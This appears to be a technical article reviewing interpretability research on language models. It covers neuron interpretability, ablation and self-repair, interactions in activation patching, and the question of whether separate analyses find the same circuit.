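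These percentages are preliminary, and Cammarata says they depend on how observers treat weak activations and what they count as a single job. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI judged only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The earlier figure was for GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model.

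Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He also worries, according to the Hindustan Times article, that understanding part of what a neuron does will not guarantee understanding all of it. The second objection matters more for localisation, because a researcher who knows that a neuron usually detects pointed shapes may still miss what it does in combination with other neurons on a rare prompt.

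Interventions provide more direct evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as those made of SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control behaviour on the subject–verb agreement task that Marks and colleagues had used. Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step and could change the answer by steering them.

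Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs raised the model's loss on text by only 2.9%. Using a short description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish text that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy for a neuron with a narrow subject, because random text rarely mentions that subject. The researchers also replaced neurons' strong activations with values that a model simulated from the descriptions. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neurons, which is better evidence that the descriptions capture what the rest of the model uses.

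Mueller and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the plain dimensions of any hidden vector, including the residual stream. Goodfire's claim is about the hidden units inside an MLP, each of which has its own non-linear response, so the benchmark result for plain dimensions doesn't bear directly on it.

### Eighteen neurons and the Lion King

In one of Goodfire's demonstrations, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. As Yavuz describes it, the researchers used an attribution graph to find a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons. When they removed the group, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24, compared with 0.91 when they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

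The comparison with random neurons rules out the possibility that removing any 18 neurons would have had the same effect, but it doesn't show what information the group carries. In Yavuz's capital-city experiment, a group passed this test although its activations barely changed from one question to the next. Yavuz also notes that Goodfire's public account leaves out how the researchers chose the size of the group, how they removed the neurons, and what effect removing smaller subsets would have.

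To study these issues in smaller models, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions. For example, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires finding Simba, the bridge, and then Scar, the answer. The three models got nearly all the separate facts right but combined them correctly only about 55 to 60% of the time on the main wording, and a typical mistake was to give the bridge as the answer. Yavuz kept the questions that a model answered with a clear margin, where the margin is *m* = logit(answer) − logit(bridge).

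For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the easier question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The effect is again the fall in the margin as a share of its original size, so a fall from 4 to −2 is an effect of 1.5. An effect above 1 means the model now prefers the bridge. Yavuz measured the effect for all 4,096 subsets of each group.

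| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 chosen neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Questions that two disjoint subsets can each flip | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Median effect of the full group | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
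| Median effect with values from an unrelated two-step question | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

A few neurons were often enough to flip the answer. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that did so had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For 17 of the 28 questions whose answers the full groups flipped, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

Disjoint subsets don't have to be separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.7 and their effects add up. If the margin starts at 2, any three neurons can flip the answer, so the group contains four disjoint sufficient subsets. If it starts at 5, flipping the answer takes eight of the same neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. Yavuz found disjoint subsets in 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4 but in only 4 of 13 with a larger one. This suggests a similar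 pattern, though Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data.

The groups were much more specific than the one for capital cities. When Yavuz used the same neurons on a different two-step question, patching in values from that question's own first step, the median effect was between 0.09 and 0.18. But patching in values from an unrelated question also lowered the original margin by 85 to 92%, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the answer rather than supplying the bridge. Patching did more than disrupt the answer, since it raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 as well as lowering the answer's by 3.7.

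Disruption alone can also make the model answer with the bridge, which is already a common wrong answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, setting a separately chosen group of 12 neurons to zero changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba" without copying anything from a question about Simba. Goodfire's result therefore doesn't show that the 18 neurons encode either name. They might carry the second step of the reasoning, or something more general that the second step needs.

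Yavuz checked the disjoint subsets only by their margins, not by having the models write an answer. The search also started from neurons with large individual effects, so it could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons because the 32-billion-parameter model needed more memory than was available. Nobody has yet reported how many of those 18 neurons are needed to change "Scar" to "Simba".

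## When components compensate for or depend on one another

Imagine a model in which head A normally supplies the whole logit difference of 1.0. Head B adds nothing while A is active, but adds 0.8 when A is ablated. Direct logit attribution gives A a score of 1.0, yet ablating A lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, because B makes up the rest. Someone who relied only on ablation would treat A as a minor component, and someone who relied only on the direct score would expect the model to fail without it. B scores zero on both measures, but ablating A and B together removes the whole logit difference.

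### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers call this kind of recovery self-repair. Wang and colleagues reported an early case in the IOI circuit. After they knocked out the name movers, other heads helped to copy the name. The team suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) later reported self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

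They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts, and measured the change in the logit of the model's top answer. They expected the logit to fall by at least as much as the layer's direct contribution would suggest, because the replacement can also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it fell by less.

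Part of the reason was that a later attention layer increased its contribution. In one example, layer 20 contributed more after layer 18 was ablated. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the attention layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in how much the later layers compensated, and nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs.

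Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in that head's direct contribution to the logit. For head A, the logit changes by −0.2 and the direct contribution by −1.0, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−1.0) = 0.8. They looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct contribution was largest, and found self-repair for many later heads across several families of models. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

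Some of the recovery needs no other component to change. Before computing logits, a model divides the final residual-stream vector by a scaling factor S that is proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head often shortens the vector, so the factor falls to S′ and everything left in the vector counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

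If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 and ablating it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so rescaling alone offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. This estimate is rough because they limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100% before averaging. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with activations from other text, and on every token when they replaced it with zeros.

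Single neurons also account for part of the recovery. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head restored at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. The neurons involved differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for the recovery on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

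Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that several heads can often do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it signals to the rest that the job is done. In support, they report that the IOI backup heads begin copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. But previous token and induction heads don't seem to have replacements, so this can't explain every case, and they conclude that self-repair probably doesn't have a single mechanism. They are less worried about its effect on circuit searches, because the most important components matter so much more than the rest that they usually stand out even when ablation understates their effect.

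### Opposition that was there all along

Ablating A shows how much B's contribution changes, but not what it was before the ablation. The table gives B's contribution in three hypothetical versions of the model.

| Version of head B | A at full strength | A at half strength | A silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches on only when A is silent | 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Helps more as A weakens | 0 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
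| Always opposes A | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |

B's contribution rises by 0.8 in every version, so ablating A always lowers the logit difference by 0.2. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating components in real models oppose the signal even before any ablation. On this view, most of the apparent repair occurs because these components oppose the signal less once ablation has weakened it.

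To test this, they gave four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, pairs of true and false statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. They then weakened the core's signal in steps by setting these neurons to chosen values, and measured how later components responded.

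Let *a* be a core neuron's activation on one statement, *a*′ its activation on the paired statement, and *m* the midpoint between the two. Setting the neuron to a value *v* gives a dose of

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a*′ − *a*)

A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 reverses the signal. The table applies the formula to an invented neuron whose activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one.

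| Value imposed | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | −1 |
| 3.4 (a possible dataset mean) | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 (midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Zero ablation more than reverses the signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one, so it removes the signal from neither. If the two activations were 3.2 and 2.8, zeroing the neuron would give the true statement a dose of −15. Two studies that report deleting a component may therefore have done very different things to it.

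For each later component, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer disappeared when they replaced the component's activation with its value on the paired statement. They kept the core at the chosen dose in both runs. They found that this contribution, E, roughly follows a straight line for doses between −1 and 1:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution once the core's signal is gone, and γ is how strongly the contribution depends on that signal. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has an own value of −1.79 and a γ of −1.16, so the line gives a contribution of −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 with the signal removed and −0.63 with it reversed. The neuron works against the right answer at all three doses, but someone who had only removed the signal could mistake the rise of 1.16 for repair. The neuron supports the right answer only at doses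 below −1, where the core carries an exaggerated version of the opposite signal.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 neurons and other directions that could receive the core's signal, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. They call the 52 with a negative slope counterweights; the other 16 had a positive slope. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. This is evidence against a sudden switch, but they acknowledge that other smooth curves might have predicted these doses just as well. Below −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits.

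The figure of 68 out of 81 counts every direction whose slope passed, however poorly the line fit. In the simplest version of the fit, the line explained only 7% of the variance for one direction that passed. That version also predicted Mistral's responses at the two new doses worse than a constant would have, so the main results use separate own values for true and false statements. The ratio of counterweights to other components may not hold more widely, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

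Their definition of a counterweight is also broader than the name suggests, because it requires a negative slope but not opposition in the intact model. One direction in Mistral meets the definition but acts more like a backup. Its own value is 0.30 and its slope is −0.08, so it supports the right answer in the intact model and supports it more once the signal is removed.

The same pattern appeared in the IOI circuit, where seven of the ten heads the method could test followed the line, all with negative slopes. One true-or-false task and one circuit are not enough to show that all self-repair has this explanation. The researchers swapped activations rather than deleting them, and rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the examples they checked. They accept that rescaling may matter more for deletion, so their result doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's.

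They also tried to predict the size of each slope from the model's weights, by comparing the direction the core writes with the one the later component reads. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82. Before ablating anything, a researcher might use this comparison to decide which components to check, although it doesn't predict whether they will oppose or reinforce the signal. The comparison predicted the size of a component's effect in the intact model about as well, so it isn't specific to compensation.

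### Interaction terms in a patching score

Compensation also explains why restoring and damaging the same component can give such different results. Let *a* be 1 when head A has its clean activation and 0 when it has its counterfactual one. Let *b* be 1 when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt and 0 when it runs on the counterfactual. If B needs the clean prompt to produce its 0.8, the logit difference in the opening example is

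Y(*a*, *b*) = *a* + 0.8*b* − 0.8*ab*

The effects of patching A are then:

- damaging A in the clean run: Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) = 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2
- restoring A in the counterfactual run: Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 1.0 − 0 = 1.0
- difference between the two: Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0) = −0.8

This difference is the interaction between A and the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the same relation holds for any head or MLP layer in a transformer:

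effect of damaging = effect of restoring + interaction

The interaction is negative here because B compensates for A. It can be positive when a component depends on others, as the inputs to an AND gate do. Patching one component therefore measures that component on its own only if the interaction is zero.

The size of the interaction depends on how much the component's output changes between the two prompts, how much the rest of the model's activations change, and how far later layers depart from adding the two changes. It is zero if either change is zero or if the two effects add up. In the example, the coefficient of −0.8 on *ab* measures the departure from addition. If the prompts are so similar that *a* and *b* only change from 0.9 to 1, the interaction is −0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.008. Restoring A then has an effect of 0.028 and damaging it an effect of 0.020, so the two measures are much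 closer than before, relative to their size.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same dependence on the prompts in GPT-2 small. In a subject–verb agreement task where the prompts differ only in whether the noun is singular or plural, restoring heads and damaging them gave almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On IOI, the correlation was 0.92 when they swapped the names and 0.51 when they used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15 with unrelated names. By contrast, 99 of 129 small transformers compiled with Tracr had no interactions, so a method that finds the right circuit in such models may never have been tested on interactions.

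Researchers could reduce interactions by using very similar prompts, but might then miss components they want to find. With swapped names, both IOI prompts repeat a name, and ranking heads by the effect of damaging them leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. With three unrelated names instead, one of these heads ranks second.

The IOI circuit contains both compensation and dependence between heads. Restoring name mover 9.9 raises the logit difference by 2.58, the most of any head, but damaging it lowers the difference by only 0.29, which ranks twelfth. The nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads all rank in the top 26 when heads are damaged, but only one of them does when heads are restored, because their signals have little effect unless later heads also have clean input.

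These measurements also raise doubts about the backup heads. Wang and colleagues found eight, four of which behave like name movers. But for three of those four, losing the name movers changes the effect of damaging the head by at most 0.02. Damaging backup head 10.2 lowers the logit difference by 0.05 normally and by 0.31 after the name movers are gone. The change is much larger for head 10.7, which normally works against the right name. Damaging it raises the logit difference by 1.25 when the name movers are intact but lowers the difference by 0.27 when they are gone. The loss of this opposition therefore seems to explain more of the recovery than the heads labelled as backups do, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' account.

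Patching several components at once adds further interactions between them. In the opening example, damaging A alone lowers performance by 0.2 and damaging B alone has no effect, but damaging both lowers it by 1.0, so the interaction between A and B is 0.8. Larger sets also have interactions among groups of three or more, and the scores for single components include none of these interactions.

Because of such interactions, ablating more of a model can also do less harm. Ablating the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Shi and colleagues had seen the same pattern with connections. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, since ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the difference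 by 1.08.

### Searching for groups

A researcher can't measure every interaction, because 144 heads have 2^144 possible subsets. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-step method, JuntaLearner, to learn which groups of heads are worth testing.

1. Give every head a score of zero.
2. Add random noise to the scores and select the *k* highest heads as a group. Repeat this to get several groups.
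3. Replace each group's activations with their counterfactual values and measure the fall in the logit difference.
4. Use gradients to raise the scores of heads that make the fall larger.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, reducing *k* in stages. For GPT-2 small, *k* goes from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1.

Large groups of heads are more likely to contain both a head and the heads that compensate for it, so their joint effect can be seen. Smaller groups then help separate the important heads from the rest. The final ranking is based on the sum of the gradients recorded during training, because the scores don't preserve the size of each head's effect.

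With this method, researchers can also hold some later components at their clean values during a patch, which stops them compensating. The idea comes from philosophical work on causation. Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would otherwise have broken. Her throw makes a difference only if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Similarly, if a researcher holds B at zero while ablating A, the logit difference falls by the full 1.0. In the IOI circuit, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14 without this step. Averaging over different sets of fixed components reversed the order, with 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.

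Vaidyanathan and colleagues test whether a circuit is necessary as well as faithful, because a circuit can reproduce a behaviour that the model can also produce without it.

| Circuit | Faithfulness: keep the circuit, patch the rest | Necessity: patch the circuit, keep the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 0% |
| A and B | 100% | 100% |

A alone and the pair score the same on faithfulness, but the behaviour disappears only when both components are patched. This matters to someone who wants to disable a behaviour rather than just explain how the model can produce it.

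A circuit could also score well on necessity by including heads that every task needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore calculate a net score by subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the intended one. On Qwen3-1.7B, a version of EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on necessity in four of five tasks but had a negative net score in three of them, because it often selected the same heads for different tasks.

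They compared the methods on five tasks in each of three models, using attention heads only. Their summary scores give small circuits much more weight than CMD does. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of model and task, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
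| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

(The last three methods rank heads by signed effect, which did better here than ranking by absolute size.)

JuntaLearner with one setting per model is barely ahead of exact patching, which does not account for groups. The tuned version has a clearer lead, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose its settings after seeing which scored best on the same measure, so the lead may be partly luck. They call the benefit of starting with large groups the clearest sign that groups matter. Their statistical model estimated a benefit on every measure, but each estimate was less than one standard deviation from zero.

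Holding later components fixed did not help overall either. Holding all of them fixed lowered the estimated scores on all three measures for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved the net score but lowered the other two. None of the single settings in the table hold later components fixed, so their results come from the group search alone.

JuntaLearner's more definite advantage is speed on large models. The compute needed for exact patching grows with the number of heads, but JuntaLearner's does not. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

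## Whether a second analysis finds the same circuit

When several components can do the same job, two researchers may find circuits that pass the same tests but contain different components. Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained networks so small that they could list almost every candidate explanation.

### Every explanation of a small network

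One study's main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, so it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers tried every way of deleting neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time.

They then tried to describe each circuit as a set of logic gates. One neuron can fit several descriptions, depending on the cut-off above which its activation counts as 1. Suppose a neuron receives inputs A and B, and its activation is 0.1 when both are 0, 0.4 when only B is 1, 0.6 when only A is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. With a cut-off of 0.25, the neuron computes "A or B". With 0.5 it copies A, and with 0.75 it computes "A and B". These choices multiply across neurons, and the 85 circuits had an average of 536 descriptions each that were consistent from input to output.

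Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and searched for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms for XOR. Both matched the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network's neurons.

Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

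These totals exaggerate the disagreement. The same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations, and two circuits may differ only by a connection that neither needs. The circuits were also tested only on their output. Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same components from the circuit and the full network, might have ruled out many of them. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss, because both passed every swap.

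Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses to finding more than one explanation. Researchers could accept them all, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps control it. They could prefer the simplest, but simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments. They could also require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify every omission, or test it against several independent kinds of evidence. A unique explanation may also be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations that posit different entities but make the same predictions.

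Accepting several explanations is reasonable when the goal is to predict a model's behaviour. It's less helpful for removing a behaviour, because two circuits can predict the same outputs but contain different parts, which leaves it unclear which parts to remove.

### Different circuits that work interchangeably

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated a circuit search and compared the results in their study of copying in Pythia models. Each prompt contains a run of unrelated words and later repeats the first five, and the model should then predict the sixth. The researchers ran ACDC three times, with new words each time, on each of four word-frequency ranges and on a mixture. Across five models, this gave 75 circuits.

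The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. In Pythia-1.4B, the average index was 0.37 for circuits from different frequency ranges and 0.39 for circuits from the same range. Changing the range therefore reduced the overlap only slightly more than repeating the search with new words from the same range.

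The circuits were much more alike in what they could do. In every model, a circuit's accuracy on another run's prompts from the same range was, on average, 99 to 102% of its accuracy on its own run's prompts. In Pythia-1.4B, adding the edges found in only one condition to those found in all five raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the range where the search had found the extra edges, and by 73 points on the others. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. Repeating a search and keeping the edges that recur is therefore a practical way to find the stable part of a circuit.

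To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. Under one rule the model copied a word from the prompt, and under the other it used a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

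Another of their tests is less convincing. They copied the residual stream at the final position between prompts with words of different frequencies, and the answer followed the copied vector at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But they report this result for the layer where copying worked best, which in Pythia-410M was layer 23 of 24, and copying that late can succeed whichever components computed the answer.

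### Variants of one task

Changing how common the words are leaves the structure of the prompt the same. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made larger changes in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. Their IOI variants included prompts with a third person and prompts with letters instead of names. In another task, entity binding, the model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what box D contains.

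They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of edges. They then tested each circuit on related variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on the second variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
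|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

The results for repeated sequences agree with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who used the same kind of copying task. A model may use one mechanism for all such sequences and several for IOI or entity binding. But when a circuit transfers in only one direction, that is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because the harder variant may need all the components the easier one needs, plus others. The seven pairs where neither circuit transferred are better evidence. Edge overlap would not have identified these pairs reliably, since their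 median Jaccard index was 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

A circuit can also combine two mechanisms without losing faithfulness. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and ran a single circuit search on Llama.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
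| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Almost all of the combined circuit's edges came from the two separate circuits. Someone who believed the prompts represented one task would have had no reason to suspect this from the scores.

Their remedy is to split the prompts before searching:

1. Estimate every edge's effect on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total estimated effect.
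3. Compress these patterns to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts with a clustering algorithm.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

This method perfectly separated prompts from different tasks. It also mostly separated the two variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. In four of those pairs, the circuits from the resulting groups clearly split the variants between them, one each, and in a fifth they did so more weakly. Circuits from random groups showed such a split in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

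The method can therefore suggest where mechanisms differ, at least when the difference is large. In these within-task tests, Rai and colleagues gave the algorithm the number of variants, which a researcher studying a new behaviour would not know. The groups also need testing, because differently worded prompts could produce different patterns even if the model handled them the same way.

### Sampling error and settings

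Some differences between circuits come from the limited number of prompts in each search. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), it was often larger than the mean.

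Averaging reduces this noise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. This is enough to tell a strong edge from a weak one, but not to separate two edges with nearly equal scores on either side of the cut-off. Small changes in the data can therefore move many borderline edges in or out of the circuit.

To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used bootstrap resampling. They repeated the search on 100 new datasets, each drawn from the original prompts with repeats allowed. The average Jaccard index across their models and tasks was 0.56. Two 100-edge circuits with that index would share about 72 edges. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the average was 0.80, but that figure excludes the subject–verb agreement task, whose prompts they didn't paraphrase.

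Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of EAP-IG returned 28 edges and another returned 10, with only three in common. The two circuits matched the full model about equally well, giving a different answer on 19% and 20% of prompts. The IOI circuits in the same model had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so differences between them are weak evidence about how the model does the task.

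Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. They distinguish instability, which more prompts could resolve, from non-uniqueness, where several circuits fit equally well and more prompts would not help. The Pythia circuits had average overlaps of 0.39 to 0.80 between runs and still worked interchangeably. The proposed standard therefore tests whether a list of edges is reproducible, which is stricter than testing whether the mechanism is.

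### Thousands of defensible analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how much a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the system's general logic. If a circuit is part of that documentation, two competent analysts should reach compatible conclusions.

Mahale studied the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, varying the search method, the ablation, the counterfactual prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. Each option came from a published implementation. Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run, so he could not choose a pass mark to suit the results. One search method crashed every time, leaving 15,840 combinations of settings.

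Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit that met the chosen threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about how many components it has and whether they are mostly in early, middle or late layers. The claims differed in 73% of pairs. The most common claim (41%) was that the behaviour came from many components, mostly in early layers. The next most common (28%) was that it came from a few components, mostly in late layers. The metric was the most influential setting, but the claims still differed in 59% of pairs when it was held fixed.

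The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges, but much of this low overlap is due to differences in size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and even if a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely within one of 10,000, their Jaccard index is only 0.001. Based on Mahale's counts for each size, about 47% of pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, whichever edges they contained.

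When he compared only circuits of equal size, the claims differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same sizes. The searches are therefore finding something real about the model, but analysts would still disagree too often for the claim to pass his test, which at its most lenient requires 80% of analyses to give the same claim. The table shows how the comparison changes with size.

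| Edges in the circuit | Number of circuits | Pairs with different claims | Same, for random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Random circuits look more stable at 500 and 1,000 edges only because they include so many heads and MLP layers. With 1,000 edges they include all of them, so they always produce the same claim. The average disagreement rate of 27% includes pairs of circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which never disagree. Among smaller circuits, 34% to 58% of pairs disagree, depending on their size.

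These figures also depend on the mix of settings. Settings that used the comprehensiveness metric produced 3,947 of the 7,561 claims because almost all of them met the threshold, compared with 22% of those that used sufficiency. The study has a single author and covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M but has not yet done so.

### Do the different circuits do the same thing?

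Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their circuits carry out the same computation despite their different edges. Mahale replies that his circuits are not interchangeable, because they are right about different prompts. He uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. They therefore agree on 82% of prompts, the rate expected by chance, so their kappa is 0. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, with a kappa of 0.015.

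The two studies may differ less than this suggests. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of prompts. The circuits' average accuracies were between 88% and 96%, so independent errors alone would give agreement of about 79 to 92%, and kappa might be near zero here too. The high raw agreement is therefore not evidence that the circuits fail on the same prompts, and the case that they are interchangeable depends on the transfer tests.

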